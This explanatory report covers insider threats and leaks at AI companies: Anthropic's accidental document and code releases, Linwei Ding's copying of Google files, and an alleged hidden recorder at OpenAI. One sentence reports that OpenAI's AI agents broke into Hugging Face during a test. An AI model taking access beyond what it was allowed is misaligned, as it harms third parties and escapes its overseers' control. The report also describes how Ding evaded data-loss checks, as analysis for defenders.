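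Later changes have been smaller. By April 2026 Anthropic had started the ambitious security research projects it had promised, and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) required the company to give its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation, especially as the company grew.

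This is a sensible way to reduce leaks, but more errors may go unnoticed because fewer employees see the full report and can complain if it is wrong. The redactions could also hide facts that are central to a disagreement, since Anthropic accepts that some of the withheld information may be material to its risk assessment.

rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes worries about offensive hacking by AI as the biggest reason for the changes in Anthropic's next Risk Report, including those in the appendix on weight security. But the report gave hacking no chapter or formal risk rating of its own.

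### The accidents of March 2026

These measures did not cover the content management system in which Anthropic prepared its web pages. In March 2026 a default setting in that system made uploaded files public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the setting left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. Nobody had to steal a password or misuse a permission to read them.

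The best-known of them were two drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model. One draft called the model Claude Mythos and the other Capybara, apparently because Anthropic had not settled on a name. In the Capybara draft, the name had been changed in the title and text, but the subtitle still used Mythos. The drafts described a class of model larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models, far ahead of other models at hacking, and very expensive to run. They also included a launch plan: a small group of customers would test the model's uses in cybersecurity before Anthropic gradually widened access.

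The public learned of the leak from Fortune. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change", and described the documents as "early drafts of content that were being considered for publication". That description was true of the blog posts and made the leak sound harmless. The Decoder did not report how long the files had been public or whether Anthropic had noticed before journalists asked, so the time to detection and the number of people who had already viewed the files are unknown.

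The most newsworthy secrets in the drafts, the model's name and the claims about hacking, would soon have become public anyway. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 11 days after The Decoder described the drafts, so rivals gained perhaps a week or two of warning. Information about the model's running costs might have stayed useful for longer. The drafts were also only a few of almost 3,000 files, so how quickly their contents would have become public is little guide to the value of the rest.

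In the same month Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Source code, the text that programmers write, usually shows how a product works far more clearly than the finished program does. A competitor could learn how Anthropic solved particular problems, and a hacker could search the code for weaknesses. The code does not contain the model's weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude without Anthropic. But once people have downloaded such code, the company cannot get all the copies back, just as Meta could not with LLaMA.

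### A small perimeter and a large company

Anthropic's weight controls would not have prevented either accident. The egress limit applies to the secure environments that hold weights, and the web drafts were stored elsewhere. Even if the limit had covered the drafts, 3,000 files averaging one megabyte each would total three gigabytes, less than a third of one day's allowance in the example above. Two-party authorisation would not have helped either, because nobody had to request access.

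Weights suit these controls because they are enormous and rarely need to leave the company. A large transfer therefore stands out, and a colleague's approval takes only a few minutes and is rarely needed. A communications team, by contrast, writes for the public, and engineers who work on Claude Code regularly send new versions to customers. Their material can be secret one day and public the next, so the company's systems have to let them release it quickly.

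Applying the controls used for model weights to everything would take a great deal of staff time. If a second person spent two minutes checking each of 3,000 files, the review would take 100 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop looking carefully after the first few hundred. Better defaults require less work. If the content system had kept uploads private until somebody chose to publish them, a draft would have stayed hidden even if someone forgot to change a setting. For software, the useful check is to inspect a package's contents before release, since no limit on outgoing data can distinguish an intended release from a mistaken one of similar size.

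The incidents don't show that the weights were at risk. A company can mishandle a blog draft and still guard its weights carefully. Because the weights are its most valuable file, concentrating on them is reasonable when security staff are limited. Leaks from elsewhere in the company can still help an attacker, though, because internal documents may reveal who has access, what systems are called and how projects fit together. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly guessed the model's location with the help of leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

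Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters against biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not run on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models there and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that the filters did not cover these users. No weights or documents leaked through the gap.

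## Google and Linwei Ding: a year of copying by an authorised engineer

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not require protection against employees who already had access to the systems that process the company's model weights. Linwei Ding was a similarly trusted employee at Google, though he took technical documents rather than weights. He copied more than a thousand files to a private account between May 2022 and May 2023, and Google did not find out until the end of December 2023. The public record of what Google's controls missed is unusually detailed because the case went to trial.

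### From the first upload to the arrest

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He helped write the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and the job gave him permission to read confidential material about the chips, the software and the models that used them. Most of the dates below come from the first indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

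On 21 May 2022, Ding started uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google Cloud, Google's commercial storage and computing service. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, emailed to offer him a job as chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and attended meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, investors heard that he owned a fifth of the company.

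The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. By the end of that month Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software to manage AI training on large numbers of chips. He did not tell Google about either company. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at a conference held by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that was backing him. Five days later he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was away, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of his Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

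Google noticed nothing until after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave the company. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public information he had taken. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and on 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

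He also downloaded the earlier files from his cloud account to his own computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing the statement.

On about 29 December, Google learned of Ding's Beijing presentation. It remotely locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage from the entrance showed the colleague using Ding's badge. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding's flight, and federal agents arrested him two months later.

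Google therefore took 587 days to detect the copying. Ding uploaded files over the first 346 days. Google discovered this 241 days later, after it learned of a public talk he had given and so knew whose records to search.

### Why the controls did not register the copying

Google had most of the controls expected of a large company. Staff logged in with two-factor authentication from devices that Google recognised. Data-loss prevention software monitored some transfers out of the network, and the company logged uploads to outside storage services. Automated tools and analysts searched the logs for suspicious patterns, such as an employee badging into one office while logging in from elsewhere.

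Login checks could not stop Ding, because he was the person he claimed to be. Restricting files to people who needed them did not help much either. Prosecutors wrote that Google limited the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. His lawyers described much looser access. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Both accounts could be true if prosecutors did not count most of the widely available documents as trade secrets. If the lawyers were right about even some of the important documents, Google was relying almost entirely on noticing theft after it happened.

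The data-loss prevention software missed the uploads because Ding pasted the original files' contents into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as new documents and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying the material as Google's (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Software that recognises protected files by their labels or origin has little information by which to identify text once someone has moved it into a new file. Using the application was not suspicious in itself, since Ding had kept notes about his work and private life in it from his first day, according to The Wire China.

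The amounts were also small. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, an average of fewer than four a day over the 346 days. At 100 kilobytes a page, their roughly 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes, too little to exceed an egress limit designed to protect model weights.

The badge trick worked because a door reader identifies the badge, not the person holding it. Google's software could have detected the mismatch if Ding had logged in from China the same day, but Google restricted network access from China, so there may have been no login to compare with the badge record.

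Google had its best chance to stop Ding on 8 December. It had caught him within six days of an upload, and its logs contained a year of earlier ones. The indictment doesn't explain why Google noticed this upload and not the others, or how far back the investigator looked. Three weeks later, Google uncovered the theft by searching his past activity. An earlier search might have stopped him from downloading the files to his own computer.

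### Reconciling the numbers

Published accounts of how much Ding took vary from 500 files to 14,000 pages, mainly because they count different things.

| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 files | Confidential files in his first personal account |
| Second indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 files | Confidential files he uploaded, on a revised count |
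| Trial and later hearings, 2026 | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
| Trial, January 2026 | 105 documents | Those the government said contained trade secrets |
| Verdict announcement, January 2026 | More than 2,000 pages | Confidential information containing trade secrets |

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* gives the revised file count, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the totals. The 2,000 pages are probably the 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* confirms that the case focused on those 105. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from GPUs (the graphics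 chips widely used for AI), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

The second indictment charged Ding with 14 counts: one of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence was 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

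Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that Google and the prosecutors were treating breaches of workplace rules as crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

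Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand in June but had doubts about the espionage convictions, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had ruled earlier in the case that a theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored it, as Courthouse News reported. The problem was that the jury had convicted Ding for copying between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence about Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023.

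Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, when he was seeking business with state bodies and had already applied to a government talent programme. Chhabria doubted that they had presented that download to the jury as a theft, and he did not see how moving files Ding had already stolen could be a new theft. He wrote that even the later evidence only suggested an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

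The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding on the espionage counts, but it reflects badly on Google, whose systems missed the scheme for 19 months even though it was presumably cruder than one a foreign intelligence service would have run.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, both relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, also reported a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported $2,500. One figure is probably a typing error, but it is unclear which.

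Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that the government must meet a demanding standard in such an appeal.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called this "egregious" and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department acted under a 2022 law against intellectual property theft, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The US government had used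 that law only once before, and never against Chinese companies. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that a week later China published draft rules that would let it punish foreign companies for stealing Chinese trade secrets.

### What a year in prison deters

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that the publicity and the damage to his life would be enough to deter others, since he would "never again hold a position of trust at a technology company" and might have to leave the United States. Judge Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would be too weak a deterrent, and sentenced Ding above the standard range of zero to six months.

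Courts have given longer sentences for similar crimes. Anthony Levandowski, who stole secrets from Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, got 46 months for taking more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, the department announced. By comparison, Ding's restitution is about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered him.

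A longer prison sentence deters only someone who thinks he may be caught. If a thief puts his chance of conviction at 10 per cent, a 12-month sentence gives him an expected 1.2 months in prison. Raising the sentence to 46 months increases this to 4.6 months, while raising the chance of conviction to 40 per cent instead increases it to 4.8 months. Better detection probably deters more than this calculation suggests, because people tend to discount distant punishments, and Ding received his sentence more than four years after his first upload.

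Ding's lawyers had a point about his career. A highly paid engineer who wants to keep working in Silicon Valley risks much more than a year of freedom, and his employer can also sue him under civil trade-secret law. An engineer who plans to emigrate has less to lose. Ding was nine days from his flight when Google discovered the uploads, and a criminal sentence would have meant little to him once he was in Beijing. Sanctions can affect people there, and they may make investors ask what a founder has brought from his last employer. They will do little to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers say is defunct.

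The trial's effect on other employees is hard to predict. They learned from it that Google kept logs that prosecutors could use to convict them years later, but also that a simple method of copying had worked for almost a year.

### Three engineers charged in 2026

In February 2026 a grand jury charged three more Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (2026) names Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. No court has decided the allegations, and the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* notes that the defendants are presumed innocent. The allegedly stolen material mostly concerned the security of phone processors, though some of it described a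 chip component that runs AI.

Prosecutors allege that Samaneh, a hardware engineer at Google, sent more than 300 files to channels on an outside messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023. Soroor allegedly sent more than 35 during an internship at Google in 2022. Some of the files then reached the work laptops that Khosravi and Soroor used at two other chip companies.

Google detected the copying twice. In June 2022 its systems found that Soroor had downloaded internal files to a USB drive. She signed a statement saying she had deleted everything and sent nothing to outsiders. According to the indictment, the statement was false, and Google did not discover the messaging channels for another year. In July 2023 its systems detected Samaneh's uploads, about 23 months after they allegedly began. Google interviewed her, cut off her access and dismissed her in September. She signed a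 statement admitting the uploads but denying that she had shared the files.

Prosecutors say the method then changed, and that from August 2023 Samaneh's phone was used to photograph Khosravi's computer screens while they showed his employer's confidential material. About 24 of these photographs were allegedly taken on the night before the couple flew to Iran in December. Data-loss prevention cannot detect someone photographing a screen, and the indictment mentions no alarm at Khosravi's employer. When FBI agents searched the family's home in March 2024, they found a laptop with more than 800 photographs of screens showing material from Google or Khosravi's employer.

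If the allegations are true, Google accepted a false signed statement from each sister, as it did from Ding. It had few better options for files in private accounts, which an employer cannot search freely. A false statement can also help prosecutors later by showing that the employee knew she was doing wrong. But a company cannot rely on such a statement to learn how much is missing. After the USB alarm, Google would have done better to check Soroor's other transfers in its own logs, which covered messaging services and might have exposed the channels in 2022.

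### Why most alarms are false

Most employees who set off an alarm like the one that led to Ding's interview on 8 December are probably innocent, so the failure was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. If a company has 5,000 staff, three of them thieves, and its monitoring program flags 80 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest employees, it will flag an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 thieves and 4,997 × 0.01 ≈ 50 honest people. About one in 22 flagged employees would be a thief.

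A program that caught all three thieves would hardly improve this, because the 50 false alarms would remain. Reducing the errors on honest staff helps much more:

| Honest staff wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that point to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 83% |

The table holds the detection rate at 80 per cent, which is generous, because a company usually reduces false alarms by making the program less sensitive, and it then misses more thieves. The number of thieves is also invented, because a company can count only those it has caught.

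Monitoring is still useful despite these figures. If the program assesses each employee once a year, 52 alarms are one a week, which a single investigator could handle. But the company can't dismiss or accuse people because of an alarm that is wrong 21 times out of 22. It needs a second check that relies on different evidence. If that check clears 95 per cent of the honest people and flags 90 per cent of the thieves, about 2.5 honest employees and 2.2 thieves remain, and a full investigation of each becomes reasonable. A search of the employee's past transfers would be a better second check than an interview, because the results are harder to explain away. In an interview a thief can lie, and an investigator who has heard twenty innocent explanations will tend to believe the next one.

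If the program checks staff every month instead, it produces about 600 false alarms a year and 3,000 in five years. If errors are random, the share of honest staff flagged at least once in *n* months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 45 per cent after 60 months. In practice, errors would fall more heavily on people whose jobs involve moving files. Investigators would get used to clearing the same people, which would help a thief with such a job.

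Running an unchanged program for longer steadily adds false alarms but may catch few more thieves, because it can keep missing the same person for the same reason. Ding lasted almost a year because throughout that time the software could not recognise what he was uploading. Government agencies have had the same problem with spies who served for decades. If misses were random, a thief with a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice each month would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting three months.

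Old logs are useful because a company can search them again when it has a new suspicion or better detection software. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads only because it still had records from 19 months earlier. If it had deleted records after a year, it would have lost those covering his first seven months of copying before it looked.

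## OpenAI: a hidden recorder and wide internal access

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recorder hidden in a room that he had no permission to enter. Ding, by contrast, copied documents that his job allowed him to read. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided the case. The arrest prompted people who knew OpenAI well to describe years of internal warnings that too many employees had access to too much information.

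### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments.

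The device was the size of a thumb and built around a computer that Amazon listed for $24. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing the criminal complaint, that OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. The room had no camera in September, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder. Cameras elsewhere filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates.

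Much of the published evidence against him consists of questions to a chatbot. Between 24 and 30 September, an account that was associated with his wife and shared several identifiers with his own was allegedly used to ask how to build, hide and remotely control a recorder. Some of the questions mentioned the MAC address of the device that OpenAI found, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*. A MAC address identifies one piece of network hardware, so mentioning it is much stronger evidence than a general interest in electronics. OpenAI said that it had used its own AI to identify the employee.

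Prosecutors say a camera installed in the room after the discovery filmed Alfozan on 5 October as he entered and looked behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a bag he had left unattended in another room, containing a second, similar recorder and his wallet and identification. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest.

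### One charge, and a growing collection of recordings

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* noted that the 27 October indictment does not include charges of theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. Prosecutors have also not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer William Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character". His lawyers later argued that he was an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intent.

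OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the company's most valuable files, but the statement didn't cover the plans and research discussions that a recorder in an executive conference room would collect.

On 23 November, prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many involving possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, made AI transcripts of some and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone allegedly held a photo of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between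 OpenAI and another company.

These allegations would lengthen the time to detection. OpenAI found the recorder behind the television after about two days, but recordings from throughout September would mean that the eavesdropping had gone on for up to a month. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings and attributes them to the device in the conference room. That device could not have recorded so much in two days, so either it was also in the room earlier or something else, possibly the second recorder or a phone, made most of the recordings.

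Prosecutors have also been inconsistent about how serious the case is. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said they had "certainly" found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be accurate, because proving theft requires showing what he intended to do with the material as well as that he had it. David Rizk, who also represents Alfozan, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

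Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Vince Chhabria, the judge who sentenced Ding, questioned in November whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

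### Why restricting the room was not enough

Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room. If prosecutors are right about the footage of 5 October, Alfozan walked in anyway. It is unclear whether the door had a lock or a badge reader, or whether OpenAI deliberately left the room accessible that day to see who came back for the recorder. Restricting who can book a room does not stop someone from entering it when it is empty and hiding a device.

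OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check, according to Antena 3. If someone plants a device at a random time and every check works, it stays in place for half the interval between checks on average, or about three and a half days with weekly checks and 15 days with monthly ones. Even the shorter period could cover many meetings. Checks also miss a recorder that someone brings in before a meeting and takes home afterwards. If the September recordings are what prosecutors say they are, OpenAI had failed to detect recording for much longer before the quick discovery on 30 September.

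The controls that protect weights are of little use here, partly because speech takes up so little space. At 32 kilobits per second, 160 hours of audio would take up about 2.3 gigabytes. If the speech were continuous, at 150 words a minute, a transcript would run to 1.4 million words but take up less than 10 megabytes. The recording also doesn't have to cross the company's network, since a person can carry the recorder out in a pocket, so an egress limit or data-loss prevention software would have no transfer to block.

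Physical measures are more useful. A badge-controlled door would have kept out an employee without permission, or at least recorded his entry, and a camera in September might have shown who planted the device. Blocking the television's USB port would have meant the recorder had to run on a battery, which limits recording time. None of these measures would stop an executive entitled to attend from recording the meeting on a phone, and preventing that would require everyone to leave their phones outside.

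### What an internal AI tool can put together

Before 28 September, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool a series of questions about OpenAI's offices and leaders. An employee could have a good reason to ask any of them:

| Subject of the questions | An ordinary reason to ask | Possible use in planning a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities | Arranging a team meeting | Finding rooms suited to important meetings |
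| Calendars | Finding a free hour | Learning when a room is busy or empty |
| Locations of senior leaders | Getting a quick decision | Choosing which room to record |
| Meetings with outside partners | Preparing for a visit | Choosing which day to record |

Antena 3 identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI product. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly used it to ask about meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly looked for information about the ministry's visit to OpenAI on 9 September, then asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

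Permission systems handle this poorly because they usually check one document at a time. An employee may be allowed to see a floor plan, a calendar and a chat message, and no rule covers what he can work out from all three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned of assistants that show people material they aren't allowed to open, but in this case every answer could have been within the rules.

People could combine harmless facts long before AI, but they had to know where to look and spend hours reading. A company-wide search tool does most of the searching and reading in seconds. It also makes old permissions more dangerous, because a single question can now bring up a file that nobody would have found by chance.

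The company does gain a better log, because a typed question shows what an employee wanted to know, which a record of opening a calendar rarely does. OpenAI could look for employees whose questions about executives' movements do not fit their jobs. But it would get many false alarms, because assistants and event staff ask such questions every day, and a careful thief could avoid notice by spreading questions over several months. It would probably be better to exclude executives' calendars and sensitive outside meetings from the tool's searches for anyone who doesn't need them, a change most engineers would hardly notice.

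### Years of warnings about shared code

Some OpenAI employees were worried about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised their concerns with top leaders and the board, according to a report NDTV carried in November 2026. Some of the employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily.

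Their main example was the "monorepo", a single repository in which OpenAI stored most of its code, so access to the code revealed a lot about other projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to an employee's own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may have discouraged some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

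OpenAI disputes the suggestion that its most valuable material was in the monorepo. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain the weights, other critical details of its models or all of its code. One of the five people agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. This is a good response to concerns about the weights, but it doesn't settle how much a competitor could learn from the code that is still shared. Knowing how a company trains and tests its models can save a competitor time even without the weights.

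A hacker from outside the company stole information about GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023. According to OpenAI, the intruder got into only those Slack channels that all staff could use. That limits the breach, but it also means employees had discussed details worth stealing where every colleague could read them. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about his fear that China could infiltrate the company.

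According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI has since restricted some projects to approved groups and tightened controls in its offices, but it also cut its insider-risk team that year. Restricting projects reduces what one employee can take. An insider-risk team looks for employees misusing the access they still have, so the cuts may have weakened detection just as the company was improving prevention.

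In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The firm said the researchers reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to make similar attacks less likely. The incident is a strong argument against wide access, even at a company that trusts all its staff, because anyone who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions.

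The same month, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which brought scrutiny from the White House and other officials. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move came before anyone found the recorder, so the Alfozan case cannot have caused it. It is a large commitment if the engineers stay, but reassigning them for a few months would do little about permissions that have built up over years. OpenAI also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people said it had not done before.

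Anthropic has had similar trouble. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records.

### How much delay is security worth?

AI research grew out of universities, where people openly discuss unfinished work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture. Openness helps them hire researchers and may lead to breakthroughs. It also saves time, because researchers can read about another team's failed experiment instead of repeating it, and engineers can fix bugs in shared code without waiting for permission to see it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with such intense competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

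The argument for restricting access is that speed is worth less if a rival gets the results anyway. Suppose that restricting access slows a company's research by 5 per cent, or about 18 days a year, and that a serious leak would let a rival catch up by 90 days. The restriction is then worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 20 percentage points (18 divided by 90). If it slows research by 1 per cent, a reduction of four points is enough.

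These figures are invented, but they suggest why restricting a few projects may be easier to justify than restricting everything. Restricting access to one important training method delays few people, and a leak of that method could lose the company far more than 90 days. Closing the whole codebase would slow everybody down, often to protect code that no rival wants.

DePue's remark also points to a weakness in leaving this decision to the companies. A company considers the lead it would lose, but not the full harm to other people if a hostile government gets the technology. So it will tend to accept more risk than the public would want, even if its managers weigh their own interests perfectly. Delays can also harm the public by holding up useful products or safety research, but a company already has strong commercial reasons to avoid them.

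### Attempts to recruit employees

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* reported that the royal told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as full agreement, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

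A job offer is legal, and nothing in these messages shows that anyone asked him to spy. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. The exchange about stock does show a side effect of paying people to stay. An employee who has half decided to leave may keep all his access for months while he waits for his shares.

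Some of Alfozan's Saudi connections were public. A venture capital firm in Riyadh listed him as a partner, and he had spoken on a podcast about eventually returning home. Companies can require employees to disclose outside roles such as the partnership, then keep them away from negotiations in which they have an interest. Treating foreign ties as evidence of disloyalty would be a mistake, since AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and nearly all of them are presumably honest.

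OpenAI had been warning its staff about spies before the arrest. In one training scenario, which Mint described in a report from The Wall Street Journal, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Trainers also warn of people who offer money, listen in cafés or start a romance to get information. They tell employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner to spy. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

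This training is cheap and probably prevents some careless leaks. It is much less useful against an employee who wants to help the person approaching him. For example, it is unlikely to have deterred Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information linked to the kingdom's critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

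Nobody knows how many such people work at AI companies. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no evidence for the number. Presumably, far more of the approaches AI staff receive come from rival companies offering ordinary jobs. Such offers can lead to leaks too, and OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

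## Employees who move to competitors: AI lawsuits and the longer record of chipmakers

An engineer who moves to a rival takes what she has learned, which leaves no trace on a laptop or in a server's logs. She may also take copies of files. Copying usually does leave traces, which her old employer can find months later, and a court can order her to return the copies.

The difference between copying documents and remembering them is less clear in practice. Someone who rereads forty design documents in her last week will know them much better when she starts her new job, even if she copies none of them. The logs will show that she opened documents her job allowed her to open.

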